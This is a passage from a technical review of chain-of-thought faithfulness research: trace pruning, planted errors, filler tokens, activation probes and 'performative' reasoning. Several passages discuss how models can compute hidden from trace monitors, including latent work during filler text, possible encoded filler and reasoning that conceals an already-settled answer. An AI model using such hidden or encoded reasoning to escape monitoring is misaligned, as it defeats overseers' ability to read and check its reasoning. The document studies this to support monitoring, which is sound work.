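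They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and asked for the answer again. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This test shows which steps the model needs to read when it answers, but a removed step might still have helped it write the steps that remained.

A training experiment avoids that problem, because the model has to write the shorter trace itself. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps. On new MATH problems, its average trace shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but that is roughly the share that remained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, traces became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76 to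 87 per cent. About a third of the original text on MATH was unnecessary, at least for a model trained on shortened traces.

### Testing a measure on models trained to reason post hoc

Nobody knows for certain which of a normal model's traces are post-hoc, so it is hard to check whether any of these tests work. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, therefore trained a model to reason post hoc and tested a measure of necessity on it. Instead of cutting the trace sentence by sentence, they removed all of it. They then compared the probability of the model's original answer with the trace, p, and without it, q:

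necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The result is near 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the trace, and 0 if its probability stays the same. Because the measure uses probabilities, it can detect an effect too small to change the answer, but it can also exaggerate such an effect. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives 0.83, even though the model would almost always answer correctly in both conditions. A high value alone therefore doesn't show that the model needs its trace for accuracy, and researchers should report accuracy alongside it.

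Liu and colleagues used Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and three tasks: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating with dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. They chose tasks on which another small model scored below 20 per cent without a reasoning trace and above 90 per cent with one. For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of Olmo on 5,000 ordinary worked examples. They fine-tuned another copy on the same examples with the correct answer added to the prompt, so that it learned to write out a solution when it already had the answer.

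As training went on, necessity fell in the post-hoc model compared with the ordinary one on all three tasks. The measure can therefore detect this kind of post-hoc reasoning, but the test was easy because the prompt still contained the answer after Liu and colleagues removed the trace, so the model only had to copy it. A normal model would have to work out the answer in its own layers, and the answer might be only partly settled when the model starts to write. They did not test whether their measure can detect post-hoc reasoning in that case.

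They also warn that removing a trace may disrupt some models more than others, depending on how rigidly the models were trained to write one, and that this would inflate the necessity values of the models it disrupts most. They therefore compare each altered model with its original version, which is fairer but assumes that the original was not already reasoning post hoc.

### Planting an error and making the model continue

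Early answering prevents a model from finishing its reasoning, but the test in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does not. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there to a final answer.

They give the example of a girl who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The altered step says that she buys 7 and has 12. There are three possible outcomes:

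- *Silent bypass*: the model continues as if nothing had happened and answers 8.
- *Self-correction*: it points out that she bought 3 apples, not 7, and answers 8.
- *Error propagation*: it accepts the altered step and answers 12.

Jia and Mu used another language model to tell bypass from self-correction, but the share of correct continuations it classified as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how its instructions were worded. Error propagation is the more reliable measure, because checking whether a final answer is wrong takes much less judgement. The table gives the rate of error propagation for three models, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

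| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors in the trace more often on tasks where they were less accurate. Llama, the weaker of the two, followed them more often than Gemma on all three tasks. As in the 2023 results on model size, a model depends more on its trace when a question is hard for it. Jia and Mu conclude that traces have little effect on the answer on easy tasks but that the answer depends on them more as difficulty increases.

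It is too strong to call the written reasoning "decorative" on easy tasks, because the model can reread the question after the altered step and redo the calculation in writing. Gemma's 3.9 per cent on GSM8K shows that the model seldom depended on one particular step being right, but it might still have needed to write a trace.

Errors spread less often when Jia and Mu planted them later in the trace. For Gemma, the rate was 33.5 per cent a quarter of the way through, 27.4 per cent in the middle and 22.5 per cent at the three-quarter mark. The True-Thinking Score shows the opposite pattern, with later steps mattering more, because the tests differ. Jia and Mu let the model continue after the error, so an early error can affect many later steps. For the True-Thinking Score, the model must answer immediately, before an early step has had much chance to influence the answer. Figures from the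 two methods therefore cannot be compared directly.

### The effect of the edit and the effect of the task

Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators on GSM8K, but on the other two benchmarks they inserted misleading text, such as a confident statement of a wrong answer. The difference between the benchmarks could therefore come from the type of edit. To separate the two, they also tried misleading text on GSM8K and altered numbers on multi-step arithmetic, a harder task from BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma's rates of error propagation were:

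| Edit | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more on the harder task with either type of edit. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8 per cent of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of edit. These figures understate the importance of the type of edit, because their measure of difficulty ranks four groups of tasks and so also picks up other differences between those groups. Within multi-step arithmetic, the type of edit makes a difference of 46 points.

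That difference is perhaps the study's best evidence that a model uses what it has written, since Gemma seems to have calculated with the written number. Both edits disturb the trace on the same kind of question, so disruption alone cannot easily explain why altered numbers do so much more damage. The size of the alteration hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number spread errors in 68 per cent of cases, and doubling it did so in 66 per cent.

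Misleading text can also have effects unrelated to reasoning. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K traces, the model wrote nothing further in 97.7 per cent of cases, apparently because it treated the inserted sentence as its final answer. Jia and Mu exclude these cases from their main results.

Jia and Mu attribute the low rates for the DeepSeek model to reinforcement learning, which they think taught it to check its work. But this model was trained to imitate traces from the larger R1, so it would have learned any such habit from those traces. There may also be a simpler explanation, because the researchers altered only the numbered solution that the model writes after its trace. If the full trace was still in the input, the model could have copied the correct answer from it. The weaker pattern in this model is therefore poor evidence about how reasoning models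 use their traces.

### Difficulty, instability and serial computation

A model's answers to hard questions are less stable, which could produce some of the pattern even if the model ignored the planted errors. Any change to a trace, even a harmless one, may lead the model to continue differently. The new continuation will probably still reach the right answer if the model nearly always gets the question right, but it may well go wrong if the model gets it right only half the time. Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had answered correctly, but it could have got some of them right by luck on a single attempt.

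They report no control in which the model continues from an unaltered trace. Since they always had the model choose its most probable next token, such a control should reproduce the original answer. A more informative control would be to reword a step without changing its meaning and count how many answers change. Without that, it is unclear how much of Gemma's 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard comes from the planted errors.

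Jia and Mu checked whether words that appeared only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, 38 per cent of these words reappeared when the answer was wrong, compared with 27 per cent in cases of bypass. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.7 and 0.8 per cent. The difference is in the same direction, but such low figures are weak evidence that the model followed the planted text.

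The 40.9 per cent figure is probably also too high because of scoring mistakes. In a random sample of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, the automatic scoring counted 11 wrong answers, but two human annotators found only 6. The program had misread answers that were words or letters. Human annotators found 4 wrong answers among 27 continuations from MMLU. These samples are too small to confirm a difference between the two benchmarks.

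Comparisons within MMLU are more reliable, because the questions share one format and the annotators agreed with the scoring on every sampled continuation. Error propagation ranged from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93 per cent, to 52.2 per cent on college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36 per cent. The missing control affects these figures too, but the type of edit and the scoring cannot explain the difference between subjects.

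The highest rate in MMLU, 53.7 per cent, was for "global facts". These questions mostly require a model to recall facts and figures, not to carry out a long series of dependent steps. The figure comes from only 54 continuations, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 41 and 66 per cent, but even the lower end is far above the rate for psychology. When a model can't recall a fact, it may use whatever the trace contains. Its answer then depends on the trace, even though serial computation could not have supplied the fact.

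Conversely, errors can spread rarely even when a task has many dependent steps. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about people who repeatedly swap objects, Gemma's rate was 18.5 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. Scoring mistakes may have inflated the sports figure, but they are unlikely to have made the swaps figure too low. Xin's larger models nearly always followed an error on a similar task. However, Xin replaced the arrangement that the next step had to update, whereas Jia and Mu inserted misleading text, which a model can ignore while it reworks the swaps.

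## Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens

A reasoning trace could help a model in two ways. Its words may carry intermediate results that the model uses later, or its tokens may simply give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Deleting the trace removes both the words and the positions. Replacing it with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, removes only the words, so any remaining advantage over an immediate answer cannot come from the content of the trace.

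### More width but no more depth

The computation forms a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Information moves up and to the right, never down. Each dot adds a column, so 100 dots add 6,000 cells in a model with 60 layers. The model can compute all the new cells in a row at the same time, but every path from the question to the answer still passes through only 60 layers.

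A written trace adds a route from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. In a model with three layers, the longest chains are:

- *With two dots:* question → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → answer. The path may cross into the dots' columns on the way up, but it has only three steps.
- *With two written tokens:* question → layers 1 to 3 → first token → layers 1 to 3 → second token → layers 1 to 3 → answer. This path has nine steps.

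A filler token such as a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to layer 1. Filler therefore suits work that the model can divide into independent parts. According to the Necessity theorem of He and colleagues, it cannot raise accuracy above a task's ceiling.

### What filler can add in theory

Theorists also call filler tokens pause tokens or padding, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out that adding a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC0. Suppose a circuit with m³ gates can reproduce the model on a text of m tokens. If n² dots follow an input of n tokens, the circuit needs about n⁶ gates, which is still polynomial, and its depth stays the same.

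But a transformer without filler probably cannot solve every problem in TC0. Pfau and colleagues describe the problems it may be unable to solve by their quantifier depth, which is the number of nested "there is" or "for every" statements needed to define them. "There is a zero on the list" has depth 1, and "there are three numbers on the list that add up to zero" has depth 3. For a problem of depth k on a list of n items, n^k dots are enough, because each dot can check one combination of k items. A list of 20 numbers has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of three, and 8,000 dots could check them all at once. The model must work out from a dot's position which combination to check, and Pfau and colleagues are not sure that standard position encodings allow this.

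London and Kanade proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler tokens, which they call pause tokens, add computational power to constant-depth transformers whose width grows logarithmically with input length. At constant precision, these models can solve only some of the problems in AC0 without pause tokens, but can solve all of them with a polynomial number of pause tokens. At logarithmic precision, pause tokens let them solve every problem in TC0, the known upper limit for these models.

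In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Parity is outside AC0, so a constant-precision model could not solve it at every input length, even with pause tokens. The experiment is therefore consistent with the result for logarithmic precision, or with inputs short enough that the difference in precision doesn't matter.

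### Small transformers that learned to use dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a 4-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on two tasks. In the first, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every place. Each place is added separately, without carrying, and only the last digit of the sum counts. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three strings add up to 10 in both places (1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7).

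A written solution lists the sum of every pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The string 27 completes the pair that sums to 83. None of these sums depends on another, so six dots can compute them in the same layer. In the next layer, each dot checks for a third string that completes its pair, and the answer position then checks whether any dot has found one. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, which requires more dots but the same number of layers.

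With filler, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on 3SUM. Models without filler did much worse on longer lists, despite training for five times as many steps, and the gap widened as lists grew to 12 strings. Four layers may still be enough to handle 12 strings without filler, since one theoretical estimate suggests that a transformer with only 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM on lists of up to 10,000. Pfau and colleagues consider that estimate unrealistic because it ignores what models can learn, so the dots may have helped the model learn a task that a transformer of its size could already compute in principle.

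In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs on a list that add up to zero. A transformer can do this in one pass, so the researchers disguised the list by shifting its digits, and revealed only at the end which of ten sets of shifts they had used. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model cannot undo the shifts at the positions where the list first appears. The filler comes after the shifts are revealed and repeats the disguised list with dots in between, which gives the model new positions at which to recover the original digits. Accuracy with filler was 94 per cent. The task resembles a long document followed by a question, where the model processes the text before it has the question.

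Both successes required training data that mixed dot sequences with traces that wrote out the intermediate results, so that the model had a target for each position where a dot would later stand. Pfau and colleagues call this dense supervision. They also tried 3SUM traces closer to human reasoning, in which the model finds triples that match in one place and then checks the other places only for those. Each later step in these traces depends on the result of an earlier one, and training on them did not teach the model to use dots effectively. Most reasoning in ordinary text has this form, so a language model would have to discover for itself how to split a problem into parallel parts. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they saw no reason in principle why a transformer could not.

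### From no benefit to gains without special training

According to Pfau and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues and Sachan found in 2023 that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Extra positions therefore could not explain why written reasoning helped those models.

Two years later, Jang, Yang and Augenstein found that filler improved accuracy in some open models that had not been trained with it (*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, 2025). They inserted spaces, line breaks, dots and other characters just before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. On the harder science questions of ARC, 64 spaces raised the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 from 42.7 to 53.0 per cent. With the best filler, this model gained 12.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained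 about 2.5 points on both ARC and the MMLU exams with enough spaces.

Jang and colleagues suggest that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. Their larger models gained less, and with spaces as filler, the two Qwen2.5 models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, never improved by more than about a quarter of a point. But size does not fully explain the results, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU with the same filler. Too much filler also lowers accuracy. With 8,192 spaces, the three largest models scored at most a fraction of a point above chance on MMLU.

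They also tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. For most of pretraining, 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC. The line breaks helped slightly only near the end of pretraining, and the gain grew to about 1 point during the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions.

These gains are weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Many MMLU and ARC questions test factual recall, and it is unclear how more computation would help with those. Jang and colleagues scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, so filler may have helped by reducing a bias toward one letter. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, so it probably overstates the gain on new questions.

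Filler tokens have had larger effects on problems with several steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites work by Ryan Greenblatt on Gemini and Claude models that had no known training with filler. When Gemini 3 Pro had to look up three facts in turn, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised its accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

### Four tasks for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

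Commercial models do not let outside researchers inspect their internal vectors. Brauer and colleagues therefore studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning to write long traces. Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, followed by a new question, more filler and a request for the answer alone. The questions came from four families:

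- *One-fact addition* combines a remembered number with a given one, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- *Two-fact addition* combines two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- *Letter position* asks, for example, for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- *Systems of equations* define invented variables in terms of one another. If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, the question may be the value of 2 × cad − 29. The model has to pass through 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129, and has nothing to recall.

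The table compares accuracy without filler and with one of the more effective fillers.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Systems of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, with smaller constants and no multiplication by 3, so the two models' scores on that task are not comparable. On two-fact addition, counting filler turned 9 per cent of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so it must have turned many others from right to wrong.

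Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well. Scrambled sequences helped about 10 points less on one-fact addition. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to process the question, because positions before the question cannot attend to it. Large models did not always benefit. Qwen3 480B gained 4 points on letter position but nothing on addition.

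Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, which did have reinforcement learning for written reasoning. When its usual reasoning trace was suppressed, filler raised its accuracy from 39 to 48 per cent on two-fact addition and from 31 to 46 per cent on the equations. Filler that the model wrote itself also helped. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 to 39 per cent when it wrote 25 dots, and to 46 per cent when it counted to 25. These figures leave out the 29 per cent of attempts in which the model did not follow the format, which may have involved harder or easier problems than the rest.

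### What the model does at the dots

Brauer and colleagues first looked at attention to find out what happens at the filler positions, which cannot be inferred from higher accuracy alone. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer normally gives about 16 per cent of its attention to the question. With filler present, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent, while the filler received 13 per cent when it was 10 dots long and 18 per cent when it was 100. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. Information therefore passes from the question through the filler to the answer, instead of going mostly straight from question to answer.

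They used a *logit lens* to see what the relay carries. This method applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens the vector makes most likely. On two-fact addition, the first number showed up most strongly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so most of its errors were in addition rather than recall. The sum was among the two strongest numbers for 22 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones.

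These readings required the researchers to know which numbers to look for. They also built a procedure that does without this knowledge:

1. Apply the lens at every dot in the upper half of the model.
2. Subtract the average result over many questions, to remove tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up the scores and keep the 50 strongest tokens.
4. Ask another language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, what the first model was thinking about.

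With Claude Sonnet as the second model, this method recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the task. Without a second model, the values were among the two strongest tokens in 35 to 85 per cent. To test whether Sonnet was inferring the values from the type of task, Brauer and colleagues gave it lists from other questions. It then found the right values about 1 per cent of the time.

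A vector can contain a number that the model never uses, so Brauer and colleagues copied vectors from one question to another to test whether the model uses them. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 50, which is 85, and another for the atomic number of silicon plus 50, which is 64. The researchers run the model on both, replace the vectors stored at the first question's dots with those from the second, and let the model answer the first question. The dots are the same in both texts, so if 64 becomes more likely, the model must be using what it computed at the dots.

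On 500 pairs of this kind with 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35 per cent of cases, but the model gave the other question's answer in only 6 per cent. The model thus uses the vectors at the dots, but not only those, since it usually kept its answer and could still read the original question.

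As expected, the effect came mostly from the positions where the lens showed the first number. On two-fact addition with 50 dots, these were 12 of the 53 filler positions, which include a few tokens from the surrounding label. Transplanting only these 12 had 93 per cent of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never made the model give the other question's answer. This is the clearest case so far of what Davies and Bearman call scaffolding, in which a model needs the forward passes that come with the text but not the words.

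### Dependence on the model, the filler and the prompt

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested filler more widely, using 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including dots, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions with 5 to 7 operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They report gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table compares results for six of the models without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The prompts included ten solved examples in both cases.

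| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but this figure is unreliable. Some models reason in words despite being told not to, particularly on hard problems. Baherwani and colleagues discard those outputs, which leaves a higher proportion of easy problems in the sample. When Opus 4.6 had to write its own counting filler, it reasoned openly in about 90 per cent of outputs. The researchers could prevent this with Opus 4.5 by writing the start of its answer. Its arithmetic score with filler was then 58 per cent, compared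 with 67 per cent when they only discarded the outputs that contained reasoning.

The kind of filler mattered much more in these experiments than in Brauer and colleagues' work. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi hurt accuracy the most when the prompt had no solved examples, but were among the most helpful when it had ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, and all 17 raised it with ten.

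Qwen3.5-397B was even more sensitive to the type of filler. Its accuracy on multiplication was 90.6 per cent without filler, 92.1 per cent with Fibonacci numbers and close to zero with the names of animals or fruits. After the lists of names, it often produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change the kind of text a model writes, and some gains in accuracy may come from a similar change that helps rather than hurts.

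Baherwani and colleagues found one gain that computation about the question cannot explain. Without solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3 per cent of multiplications right when it answered immediately and 60.9 per cent after counting filler. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them but let the answer position read both the question and the filler. The blocked filler positions had no access to the numbers, so they cannot have helped to multiply them. The benefit may come from filler redistributing attention at the answer position, or from the greater distance between the question and the answer.

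This result weakens one of the usual controls, which is to put the filler before the question. Filler placed there is useless in Brauer and colleagues' tasks, and nearly so for Opus 4.5 on multiplication, where it adds 1.6 points compared with 8.9 after the question. These differences alone don't show that the filler positions use the question, because Qwen's filler came after the question and helped even though it had no access to it. The transplants are better evidence because they change only what the model computed at the dots. Nobody has done them for Opus 4.5 or the other closed models, whose larger gains may or may not come from hidden arithmetic.

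### Attempts to train the ability

Baherwani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler better. On multiplication, the model wrote filler of its own choice, then an answer, and received an outcome reward. Within about 30 training steps, it had settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. On nested arithmetic, the filler it chose kept changing until late in training.

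The model became better at multiplication, but not by using filler. Its accuracy without filler or examples rose from 42.0 to 66.5 per cent. In a later test on 10,000 problems, a trained model scored 73.2 per cent without filler, 73.6 per cent with random numbers supplied by the researchers and 73.3 per cent with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences could be due to chance. Training apparently improved what the model could do in its ordinary forward pass.

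This failure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because Baherwani and colleagues applied the reward only to the answer tokens. Usually, a correct answer makes every token of the attempt more probable, including those of the trace. Here, the choice of filler changed only as a side effect of adjusting weights that the model also uses to produce the answer. Rewarding the filler directly might have had a different result. It might also have led the model to develop a code, since the prompt allowed it to reason through its choice and order of tokens. Text that varies with the problem in this way is no longer filler, and can pass a result back to the first layer.

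Fine-tuning on examples did not work either. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to imitate outputs in which Opus 4.5 wrote filler and then an answer. Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. Opus does the useful computation in its internal vectors, and the dots or numbers that Qwen copied don't record it. Pfau and colleagues' small models succeeded because their training data also showed the intermediate results.

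### How filler differs from a written derivation

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare how DeepSeek V3 solves the systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning, using 500 questions in each condition. With no filler, the model goes through the whole chain at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer near the top. In the earlier example, the values from lower to higher layers are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. With dots, the same values appear in the same layer order but are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it down.

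So the dots seem to give the model more room for the calculation it would have attempted anyway. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task and does not establish that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms. But it agrees with the theory. The chain has only four steps of arithmetic and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so doubling accuracy on such questions is no evidence that the model can perform more serial steps than its layers allow. The experiments do not show why the extra positions help. The extra positions may, for instance, let the model find the right variable among the irrelevant ones more reliably, or recover from a weak reading at one position by using another.

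When an experiment replaces a trace with filler, the score includes whatever the model can gain from extra positions. The large drops that He and colleagues measured on MATH-500 therefore cannot come from a lack of extra positions. But filler can also lower a score by disrupting the model, as lists of animals do with Qwen3.5-397B.

Someone who monitors traces can miss a computation if its serial steps fit into one forward pass. A model could work out a two-digit number or retrieve a fact while it writes dots or an innocent paragraph of the same length. A longer serial computation would still have to affect the written tokens, possibly in encoded form, unless the architecture allows latent reasoning.

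## Reading the answer from a model's internal activations

Editing a trace shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not when the answer forms inside the model. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for the answer in the activations. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from activations partway through the trace.

### What a probe can show

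To build a probe for multiple-choice questions, researchers have the model answer several thousand of them and save its activations at every token, along with its final choice. They train the probe on most of the questions and test it on the rest. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A probe that read one position at a time correctly predicted 32 per cent of R1's answers to exam questions, barely above the 28 per cent they give for chance. An attention probe, which learns to weight and combine all the positions so far, reached 88 per cent on average over the trace. R1 therefore doesn't seem to represent its current answer in the same form at every token.

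An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. But the text of the question does too, for anyone able to solve it, and a powerful probe might do some of the solving itself. Researchers keep probes small for this reason. Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that their normal probe only reads out what is already there. This control is weaker than it looks, because random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions, and even a probe able to solve the questions would fail when trained on them.

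Complexity theory limits what any probe can find before the trace begins. Such a probe adds only a small classifier to a single forward pass, so it is as shallow as the last pass in He and colleagues' Locality theorem. On long random lists of elements from A5, it could therefore predict the correct product only about once in 60 attempts.

### A probe at 80 per cent after a tenth of the trace

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 850 right after writing its full trace. After the first tenth of each trace, a probe correctly predicts the model's final answer for 800 of the questions.

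The 5-point gap between 80 and 85 per cent doesn't measure how much accuracy the rest of the trace adds, because the 80 per cent is the probe's agreement with the model and the 85 per cent is the model's agreement with the answer key. If the probe and the model disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, the probe's own choices could be correct on as few as 650 or as many as 950. Agreement may also differ between easy and hard questions. If the probe matches the model's answer on 95 per cent of 700 easy questions and 45 per cent of 300 hard ones, it matches on 665 + 135 = 800 overall, but the model may still have most of its computation left to do on the hard questions.

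Even where the probe is right, its success has several possible explanations:

- *Settled:* the model has chosen its answer, and the remaining text is decorative.
- *Provisional:* the model leans towards an answer, but later text could still change it.
- *Unused:* the activations contain the information, but the model does not use it to answer.

Early answering takes little compute and tests whether the model can use the information the probe finds. Suppose the model is forced to answer after a tenth of the trace. If its answer matches the one it gives after the full trace on only 400 questions, it cannot yet use much of that information. If the answers match on 800, the information is usable, but the test does not show whether the early answer is already fixed or could still change with further reasoning.

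Separating these readings requires changing the activations and the text independently. In one condition, the experimenter pushes the early activations towards a different option and lets the model write the rest of the trace. In the other, the experimenter leaves those activations alone and replaces the last nine-tenths of the trace with an argument for a different option.

| Reading | Answer after changing the activations | Answer after replacing the later text |
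|---|---|---|
| Settled | Changes | Stays the same |
| Provisional | Changes, unless later reasoning corrects it | Often changes |
| Unused | Stays the same | Changes if the model relies on the later text |

### Comparing probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of the MMLU exams and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the final answer: one from the probe, one from forcing the model to answer, and one from a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far. They told the monitor to judge which option the text favoured without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if there was none.

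On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the monitor could tell what the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. To measure this, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compare the slopes at intervals of 5 per cent of the trace:

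performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 over the trace and the monitor's rises from 0.20 to 0.90, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, and the performativity is 0.60. The measured values were:

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
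| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU mostly tests recall, so R1 can often answer without a trace, while GPQA-Diamond more often requires several steps. The contrast therefore agrees with the results from early answering. R1's forced answers, which need no probe, show the same contrast, so it does not come only from the probe, even though the probe was trained on MMLU and averaged just 68 per cent on R1's GPQA-Diamond traces.

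A value near zero still does not prove that the text reveals the answer as early as the activations do. The measure compares slopes, so it would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. At the start of R1's GPQA-Diamond traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer on about 60 per cent of questions, whereas at least one of two independent guesses would match on 44 per cent. So R1 seems to have some early information about the answer on the harder benchmark too.

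### When the model changes its mind

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the points in R1's MMLU traces where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These points appeared less than half as often in the 215 traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent (0.020 per step) as in the other 307 (0.045 per step). If reasoning on easy questions were pure performance, phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" might appear however confident the model was.

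According to the paper's abstract, these changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The figures support a weaker claim, since confident traces still contained them nearly half as often. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 per step in confident traces and 0.096 in traces with large shifts.

The timing is less clear. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on how large a shift had to be to count and how many steps the researchers included.

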